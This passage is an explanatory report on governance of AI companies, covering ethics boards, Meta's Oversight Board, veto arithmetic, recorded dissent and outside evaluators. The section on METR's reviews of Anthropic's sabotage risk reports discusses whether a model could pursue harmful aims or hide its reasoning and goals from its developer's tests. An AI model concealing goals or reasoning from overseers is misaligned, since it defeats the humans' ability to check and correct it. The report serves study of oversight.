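According to Friedman, Axon already had a duty to consult its ethics board and broke it. Firmer wording would have changed little, because only Smith had to act on it. It would have been more useful to give the duty to someone who could delay the announcement, such as a lawyer or communications chief told by the directors not to publish without the ethics board's written opinion. Smith could still have rejected the opinion, but he would have had to read it first, and the board's objections would probably have resembled those that forced him to retreat three days after the announcement. A binding veto for the board would have gone much further, and would have raised the question of whether outside experts should be able to stop a company's product.

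A duty to consult before announcing a system would have missed the problem at Microsoft, because Microsoft did not announce the India test. The duty has to begin when the first person outside the company uses the system, however small the test and whatever the company calls it. A team could still persuade itself that an early version mixed into some search results is not really the new model. A technical control that kept the model away from live users until someone had recorded the board's approval would be harder to overlook. OpenAI, which supplied the model, could have asked for one.

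Google couldn't consult the council about its own membership before the council existed, but it could have shown the list to its employees, who objected within days of seeing it, or left the choice to a separate formation committee, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. Some employees would still have objected to James, but Google could have replaced her or prepared a defence of her appointment before seven other people had publicly agreed to serve with her.

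## Should an ethics body's decisions be binding?

An ethics body should be able to stop a release when releasing a harmful product would do far more damage than wrongly blocking a safe one, as with an AI model that could help somebody make a pathogen. For most products, such as a new feature in a photo app, advice that managers have to respond to publicly is probably enough, because a body with a veto will also block some harmless releases.

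Most of the evidence on this question comes from outside AI. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on social media posts, is still operating, reportedly on a smaller budget. Independent directors at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's could overrule its owner on some matters, but they ended up in court, and by early 2026 all of them had lost or given up their seats.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

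Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019, and the board began work the following year. It reviews selected users' appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. If Instagram removes a photograph that a doctor posted to show the symptoms of breast cancer, the board can order Meta to restore it, and Meta has agreed to obey. The board can also recommend that Meta fix the software that wrongly flagged the photograph as pornography. That fix could protect thousands of other posts, but Meta only has to respond publicly to the recommendation and may reject it.

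*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, reports that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Meta agreed to be bound only where each decision has little effect on the company, and kept control of decisions that could change its products for billions of people. An AI company could do the same by letting an ethics board order the removal of a single chatbot answer but only advise on whether to sell the chatbot. The company could then truthfully advertise that its board has binding powers, even though none of them would cover releases.

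The Oversight Board is separate from Meta, so Meta can't disband it as it could a team of employees. Schuett and colleagues describe two linked bodies, a trust and a limited liability company. Meta funds the trust, the trust funds the company, and the company has contracts with the board's members. Meta chose the trustees, who formally appoint the board's members, but a committee of the board proposes new members. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice.

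The Oversight Board has since made its co-chairs managers of the limited liability company, according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. This gives the people who judge Meta more control over their budget and makes them more aware of how long Meta's money will last.

A majority of the members present decides a case, and nobody may abstain. When members disagree, the published decision usually gives both sides' reasons without naming who held them. Members can therefore put an objection on the public record without resigning, and Meta can read the arguments against a ruling it has to obey. The minutes stay private, so readers can't see how the discussion went.

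### How independent is the money?

Meta can't take back money it has paid into the trust that funds the Oversight Board, and the trustees can spend it only on the board. According to the board, Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. In 2024, Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years.

But Meta still decides whether to contribute more money. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. It also reported that staff were expecting another round of layoffs. It is unclear how these cuts fit with the 2024 commitment.

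The following month, the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would pay enough to keep the board running through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* took the figure in its title from Reuters and other outlets. If that figure is right, the payment was less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024.

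Platformer linked the cuts to Meta's wish to save money for AI infrastructure, and there is no public evidence that Meta was punishing the board for particular rulings. Even so, every member knows that Meta will decide whether the board has a budget for 2029. An irrevocable trust protects a board from retaliation, but that protection weakens as the money runs down. To keep its ethics board independent for ten years, an AI company would have to fund all ten years in advance or commit by contract to later payments.

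### Who counts the recommendations?

The Oversight Board reports that it made 317 recommendations between 2021 and its 2024 annual report, and that Meta has carried out, is still working on, or says it was already following 74% of them. The other 82 or so presumably include the ones Meta declined. In the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the co-chairs write that in every quarter of 2024 Meta accepted and implemented many more recommendations than it turned down. They say the board uses its own method and requires proof from Meta that a change has happened.

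That is better than relying on Meta's own account, but the 74% includes unfinished work. It also includes recommendations to do things Meta was already doing, which may have changed nothing. Yoshino and Lemos wrote in July 2026 that Meta had adopted a similar share of recommendations, roughly 75% in whole or in part, "by the Board's count".

Meta keeps its own count. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, wrote for the company that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal. An appendix from Meta gives the status of 89 recommendations that it was tracking in the second half of that year:

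| Status according to Meta | Number | Share of the 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 24% |
| In progress | 49 | 55% |
| Long term | 17 | 19% |
| No further updates | 2 | 2% |

The 89 recommendations probably leave out most of those that Meta finished or declined in earlier years, so they don't contradict the board's 74%. They show how much of the work counted as accepted is still unfinished.

Some of the completed work is useful. Meta began labelling AI-generated content after the board recommended it. It also gave users more specific notices when it removed posts that a government had reported as illegal. Turner reports that the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year. But a simple count of accepted recommendations gives a clearer notice the same weight as a change to the rules on political speech. If Meta accepts the easy recommendations and declines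 the difficult ones, a high acceptance rate will overstate the board's influence.

### Does the board avoid the largest questions?

Critics complain that the board spends its time on individual posts while Meta alone settles the largest questions, including how its software ranks posts and how many people it employs to check them. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) described a year in which Meta had been dismantling much of its moderation system and leaving more of the work to AI and users.

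The criticism is fair about the result but a little unfair to the board's members, since Meta limited their powers. In 2025 Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. The board had no power to prevent or reverse this decision. It criticised Meta that April for having acted "hastily", and later that year agreed to advise Meta on expanding Community Notes to other countries.

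The board's scope has widened somewhat. In the second half of 2025 it took on its first review of how Meta disables whole accounts, which matters far more to a user than the removal of one post. In a review of its first five years, the board also acknowledged its frustrations, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported.

An ethics board at an AI company could end up in a similar position if it could veto a public release but had no say in training or internal use.

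### A proposal for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. They were responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei called for both legislation and industry self-governance. They agree that laws are necessary, but think these bodies are also needed because legislators move too slowly.

One proposal would give each ethics body funding that the company cannot withdraw and members from around the world. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. The body would choose its own members and judge the company against standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as a published constitution or international human rights law. Some of its decisions would be binding and others advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

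By these standards, they find Anthropic's trust too secretive and object to its one-year terms and to the stockholders' power to override it. The comparison is useful, though the trust was never meant to rule on individual releases.

The proposal leaves open whether the body could veto a release, which is the hardest choice. Human rights law can help decide whether a system invades people's privacy, but it offers much less guidance on how good at hacking a model must be before it is too dangerous to sell. A body with a veto would therefore also need technical thresholds.

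The ethics body would also need to work faster than Meta's Oversight Board. Meta can restore a post months after removing it, but a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't recall every copy. The Oversight Board's rules require eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and normally two days for remote ones. A part-time body that met in person could easily fail to meet between the final safety tests and the launch.

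The board also has an interest in the idea, because the proposal comes from within its own organisation, which needs new sources of money. That does not make the proposal wrong. Carozza wrote in May 2026 that the board would share its lessons with AI developers. According to Platformer, one option in the board's talks with Meta was for the trust to create a new body that would work for other technology companies. The board would have to change its legal documents before it could take AI cases, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*.

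### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that a powerful ethics board may do too much, whereas most critics think such boards do too little. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override a company's investors for a social goal and who choose their own successors. Investors can't easily remove these guardians, and nobody can pay them according to results, because a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. The guardians may then cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming the investors and also defeating their own mission.

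The main case began in 2000, when Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's and agreed to give it a board of eleven directors. Unilever appointed two of them. The other nine chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board looked after the company's social mission and could block any use of the brand that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

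For two decades, Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disputes private. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors had insisted on this over Unilever's objections because they opposed sales in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Zinger apparently could not stop selling there and continue elsewhere, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate by location.

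Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company had also published disappointing results, so the boycott can't account for the whole loss.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to run the business permanently, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The directors' attempt to end the sales thus led to Zinger owning the business rather than licensing it, so Ben & Jerry's could no longer remove him by declining to renew his licence.

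The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sued its parent company, Unilever, in 2022, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the new company's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

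Fried and Reiter's second case is the dismissal of Sam Altman at OpenAI, after which several researchers with a reputation for caring about safety left to start competing companies. WilmerHale's finding about the cause weakens this case, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives. If so, the outcome was still a failure, but it provides less evidence of what happens when guardians act on a safety concern.

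The third company they discuss, Anthropic, has had no such crisis. They think this may be partly because a large enough majority of its stockholders can change its trust, a provision they call a "kill switch", though they acknowledge that the switch also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They expect investors not to use it when humanity is really in danger. That seems optimistic, since investors and trustees would probably disagree about whether the danger was real.

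Self-appointment doesn't always cause trouble. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and both choose their own leaders. But the trust needs Hershey's profits to pay for a school, and the foundation needs Novo Nordisk's to pay for medical research, so both want much the same thing as the investors. Self-appointment becomes dangerous when guardians who answer to nobody also have a mission that may require the company to give up money.

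The Ben & Jerry's story can also be read the opposite way, as showing that the directors had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that this kind of structure leaves a subsidiary's mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. The facts fit this reading quite well, because Unilever defeated the boycott with assets that the directors did not control. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Unilever had broken the 2000 agreement by handing over those assets. However, directors with more power could have done Unilever even more damage, so the article does not answer the complaint about investors.

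Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians will always fail, and two failures among three companies could not prove that they will. They doubt that OpenAI's current directors will soon repeat the events of 2023. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

### Would a veto on one release fail in the same way?

A veto on a release is less likely to backfire than the ice cream boycott, mainly because it keeps things as they are. Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, so its directors had to end a working business with an owner, customers and legal rights. They announced their decision more than seventeen months before the licence ran out, which gave Unilever plenty of time to find a way round them. A veto takes effect at once, and if nobody outside the company has used the model, no customers lose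 it.

The paper describes a case that looks more like a veto on one decision. In 2008 the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's proposed closing a factory in Vermont. The board objected that this would hurt the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. This account comes from the board, but if it is right, the board could prevent a single change without a public fight.

AI companies can still learn from the story of the licence to block other routes to the same result. If an ethics body vetoes a model, the company could release it under another name, give it to its own staff or license it to a partner, as in Microsoft's test in India. A veto should therefore cover anyone's use of the model or of later versions that the company has barely changed.

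An ethics body's veto should cover a narrower range of subjects. Ben & Jerry's directors believed their social mission covered the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but Fried and Reiter point out that the founding documents listed matters such as sustainable farming and charitable giving, and called the mission "nonpartisan". An AI ethics body could stretch its remit just as easily. Fried and Reiter note that many AI projects raise some safety question, so the right of OpenAI's safety committee to halt releases could extend to much of the business. A charter can reduce this risk by listing the harms that justify a veto and letting somebody else settle disputes about whether the list covers a release.

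Competition, which Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause, is a harder problem. Fried and Reiter expect guardians at one or two companies to do society little good, because competitors or departing engineers could build whatever the guardians blocked. Their view is too pessimistic when the fault is in a particular product. Stopping a medical model that recommends dangerous doses protects the patients who would have used it, whatever competitors do. Their argument is much stronger for a general capability, such as writing malicious software, that several companies are about to reach.

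### Comparing a veto with advice in numbers

How much a veto helps depends on how often the ethics body is wrong and how well managers can tell. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, of which 5 would be seriously harmful. Its ethics body flags 80% of the harmful releases and 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 4 correct flags and 9.5 false ones, so even a fairly good body is wrong more than twice as often as it is right when it objects. (The fractions are averages over many such sets of releases.)

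If every flag is a veto, the company blocks 4 harmful releases and 9.5 harmless ones. If flags are only advice, and managers override 30% of the correct ones and 70% of the false ones, 2.8 harmful releases and 2.85 harmless ones stay blocked.

The veto therefore stops 1.2 more harmful releases and blocks 6.65 more harmless ones. It does better only if a harmful release does more than about 5.5 times (6.65 ÷ 1.2) as much damage as blocking a harmless one. If blocking a harmless release costs $10 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, a harmful release would have to do more than about $55 million of damage for the veto to be better.

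A company can also let its directors override the veto. Directors have less at stake in a launch date than managers do, so suppose they override only 10% of correct flags but half of the false ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful releases stopped | Harmless releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No ethics body | 0 | 0 |
| Advice that managers can override | 2.8 | 2.85 |
| Veto that directors can override | 3.6 | 4.75 |
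| Final veto | 4 | 9.5 |

On these figures, a veto that directors can override is better than advice once a harmful release is about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongly blocked release. A final veto is better than both only when a harmful release is more than about 12 times as bad. The fifth harmful release goes ahead under every arrangement because the ethics body never notices it.

All of these rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The example assumes that managers are fairly good at recognising false alarms. If they overrode half of all flags regardless of merit, a final veto would beat advice at a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 5.5. Managers who mostly override the flags that would cost them the most money could easily be that bad at recognising false alarms. The Oversight Board's figures can't settle this, because they measure how often Meta followed a recommendation,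 not how often it was right to do so.

The rarity of harm matters even more. If only 1 release in 10,000 were seriously harmful and the other rates stayed the same, a final veto would beat advice only if a harmful release did about 2,900 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a safe one. If each wrongly blocked release lost $10 million, the harm would have to exceed $29 billion. The economic losses that OpenAI's framework counts as severe are larger than that, so a veto would still beat advice. But if each wrongly blocked release were a flagship model worth $1 billion, the harm would have to reach $2.9 trillion. This is a good reason to apply a veto only to models that have already crossed a danger threshold in testing, because a much larger share of the flags on those models will be correct.

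The example also assumes that all harmful releases do equal damage and that every block is permanent. A company can often fix a fault and try again, so a false alarm may lose it a few weeks of sales instead of the whole product. That makes a wrong veto less damaging and strengthens the case for having a veto.

Finally, it assumes that people behave the same way under both arrangements. An ethics body with a veto may flag fewer releases because its members know each flag will cost the company money. Managers may also show it less, as Buytendijk fears. If they hid enough that the body caught only half of the harmful releases instead of 80%, a final veto would stop 2.5, fewer than the 2.8 that advice stopped when managers were open.

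## How is dissent against a deployment recorded?

At AI companies, dissent against a deployment mostly stays in private minutes and messages, if anyone writes it down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a vote count or an internal objection from a named person for any of the releases described above. The most detailed public disagreements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Nuclear regulation, spaceflight and the British civil service have older procedures that make it harder for a manager to override an objection quietly.

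Recorded dissent is a written, dated statement that a named or counted person opposed a decision, with reasons. Suppose a company's ethics board votes six to four to release the medical model despite its dosing fault. The four who lost could leave several kinds of record:

- A vote count in the minutes. This shows that four members objected but not why, so by itself it is hardly recorded dissent.
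- A minority statement. The four explain which patients the fault could harm. Members of Meta's Oversight Board can do this without giving their names.
- An objection that the chief executive must answer in writing.
- A report to an outside authority, such as a regulator. The company can't edit the report or lose it, and the authority may be able to act on it.

Resigning in public also leaves a record, as it did at Axon.

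### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published criticism of its own safety argument in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 taking harmful actions on its own that would contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, from an internal team that tests the company's safety claims, and one by METR. All the reviewers saw non-public evidence. They accepted the overall conclusion but doubted parts of the argument.

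METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each disagreement with Anthropic's report by how much it matters. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. The review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones. An earlier draft listed 17 and six, and Anthropic addressed many of them by revising its report.

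The main dispute was over whether Opus 4 could be pursuing harmful aims without ever writing them down where Anthropic's staff would notice. METR thought this was possible in theory but unlikely, and that Anthropic was too confident it would see signs of it. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disputes. They chose to publish without waiting for a consensus, which let readers see a disagreement that a company could easily have negotiated away.

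METR also got a correction by asking for written answers. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including one about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

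METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged private interviews to check the answers, but had completed only one by the time it published. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic said it had received no reports of staff breaking its safety policy in connection with sabotage risks.

In 2026 METR changed its method to deal with a problem in its first review. If a company revises its report in response to criticism, the final review looks milder than the reviewers' original opinion. METR therefore published two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received on February 11 and one of the revised version of March 3. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review to readers. The later one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists the two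 significant and six minor issues that METR dropped after the revisions.

METR agreed again that the overall risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. It also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers advising before the release would not have had that evidence.

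### How five doubtful answers disappeared

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how dissent can get lost even when a company writes it down. Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model met this threshold.

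Five of the 16 had originally answered differently. Three thought the model was likely to meet the threshold, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR then discovered that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 employees thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold and one did not answer.

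METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The method was still lopsided, because Anthropic followed up with the people whose answers implied more risk. If it had questioned the other 11 as closely, some of them might have changed their answers in the opposite direction.

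The wording of the survey also hid doubts. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50% that the model met the threshold. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen it, and Anthropic would have counted that employee among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. A vote on a release has the same weakness, since a unanimous vote in favour can include several people who only just supported it.

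To its credit, Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in a separate document published with the model, which is how outsiders knew about them. But somebody who read only the Risk Report would have thought the staff were unanimous.

METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published this assessment on May 8, about three months after Anthropic released the model.

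Under the pilot arrangement, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of either of METR's 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6. It did not use the veto, and its checks led to only one change, when METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about training. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

When Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections anyway and published its opinions on October 20 and November 5, according to its list of updates. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had again questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

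### Can embedded evaluators publish their disagreement?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit them, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies now let at least some evaluators publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI's terms restrict what evaluators can learn from its staff.

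In 2025 the usual arrangement was much narrower. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that OpenAI's outside testers could publish without approval if they independently tested a model after its release. Any disagreement they published this way came too late to affect the release.

Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI supported "editorial independence". But according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as October 5. The companies feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

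Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They did not receive access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company has no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic set the categories for redaction in advance and encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

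Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, the only one in the highest of the company's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish.

Anthropic also hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing other significant business ties of this kind. A consultant who finds a serious fault may worry about losing the wider business relationship as well as the contract.

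OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the clearest on dissent. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which must include the questions it could not assess. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions.

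| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | Yes, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Anthropic's third tier, METR | Roughly that of internal risk assessors | Yes, subject to narrow redactions that METR can publicly challenge |
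| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and approved staff | Yes, but information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

OpenAI's restriction on publishing information from its staff could prevent evaluators from recording dissent within the company. If an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. That is better than silence, but the public would learn only that Apollo had heard something.

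Employees also can't speak to Apollo freely. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

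Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The criticism is fair about staff contacts but a little harsh about the publication terms, which give Apollo more freedom to disagree in public than Anthropic gives the evaluators in its lowest tier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its findings.

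In November, METR published its work on the speed of Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic provided internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates. METR also disclosed that its own team had disagreed about some of the findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied publicly that many of the conclusions matched his own, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He said the work had begun before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

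None of these terms requires a company to wait for an evaluator's opinion before it deploys a model.

### DeepMind Health's annual reports

In 2016, DeepMind Health, the medical division of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work and publish a report each year. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, led the panel. The division made Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury.

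The first report appeared in July 2017, the same week the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The reviewers criticised the original agreement between the hospital and the company as unclear. In their second report, in 2018, they pressed DeepMind Health to be clearer about its business model and warned that it might gain too much market power.

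An annual report lets advisers criticise a company without resigning or waiting for a scandal. But the panel could not stop the hospital from using Streams, and doctors were already using it when the first report came out. In November 2018 Google announced that it was taking over the Streams team, and the panel ended. The company kept control over whether there would be a third report.

### Ethics boards and nuclear inspectors

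In the United States, the federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, require research ethics boards to keep minutes showing who attended, what the board decided, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. The minutes must also give the board's reasons for rejecting a study or requiring changes, and summarise any controversial issues and how the members resolved them. The institution has to keep these records for at least three years and let federal officials inspect them.

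The rules don't require the minutes to name the members who objected, or the institution to publish anything. But if a study harms somebody, an inspector can find out whether the board discussed that danger. The votes matter because the institution's officials can't approve a study that the board rejected, though they can reject one that it approved.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with an official position can submit a "differing professional opinion" under Management Directive 10.159. The employee describes the position, explains the disagreement and assesses what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. A small panel, including one member chosen from people the employee has suggested, examines the case. A senior manager must then issue a written decision, which the employee can appeal. The employee can also ask the agency to make the file public.

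Michael Peck, an inspector who had worked at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck did not change the decision, but the agency released the file, so other engineers could read his argument alongside its answer.

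This procedure would be slow for an AI company, since Peck waited more than a year for a final answer. A company preparing a release could set shorter deadlines and still keep the panel member whom the objector suggests, which makes it harder for managers to send an objection to people who have already made up their minds.

### NASA and the British civil service

Under NASA's requirements for managing space flight projects, a person can agree with a decision, disagree but support it anyway, or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told about it. The person can keep appealing up to the head of the agency, and the final decision becomes part of the project's record.

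Writing down the agreed facts together is probably the most useful step. An engineer and a manager may find that they accept the same test results and disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. The next manager can then decide that question without first working out who is right about the tests.

NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both opposed launching the space shuttle Discovery in 2006. They worried about foam breaking off the fuel tank, which had led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew three years earlier. They recorded their objections on the document certifying that the shuttle was ready to fly. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, accepted the risk and explained his decision publicly. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, because the astronauts could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

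Discovery landed safely, but one safe flight doesn't show that the two men were wrong about the risk. Their dissent made clear who had accepted that risk and why. An ethics officer could likewise distinguish between opposing a release and opposing it strongly enough to appeal.

In Britain, the most senior official in a ministry is its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the ministry uses public money. Under the Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*, this official must object to a spending proposal that is outside the ministry's legal powers, improper, poor value for money or not feasible. The minister can overrule the objection only by giving the official a written direction.

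The official then has to carry out the order but is no longer personally responsible for the decision. A copy of the direction goes to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. The office normally passes the copy to a committee of Parliament. The ministry also publishes the direction unless keeping it confidential is in the public interest.

In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, asked for a ministerial direction on a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He wrote that he couldn't conclude the plan was good value because there wasn't enough evidence that it would deter people from crossing the English Channel. The home secretary, Priti Patel, directed him to proceed, and the ministry published both letters within days. A new government cancelled the plan in 2024. It said the scheme, under which four people had travelled to Rwanda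 voluntarily, had cost about £700 million.

A company could adopt this rule without giving its ethics officer a veto. If the officer objected to the medical model, the chief executive could release it only by naming the dosing fault in a signed order and accepting responsibility for it. The order would go straight to the directors' safety committee. A British minister's direction goes to auditors and members of Parliament whom the minister can't dismiss, so the company's rule would be much weaker if the order went only to people who worked for the chief executive.

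### What can staff report, and to whom?

An AI company's employees can record an objection without belonging to an ethics board, but the law protects only some of those objections. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful models. The developer can't punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, and can't use a contract to stop them. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

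Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter, except that an accused officer or director does not receive the report about them. This brings concerns to the board, but a company can release several models in a quarter, so the board may not hear of a concern until after the model is released.

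SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported that the medical model occasionally recommended a dangerous dose would probably not be reporting a catastrophic risk, since the model would harm patients one at a time. Other California law protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct, but an unwise release is often legal.

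European law covers more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, volunteers and former workers as well as employees, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Whistleblowers can also report directly to a public authority, and the European AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

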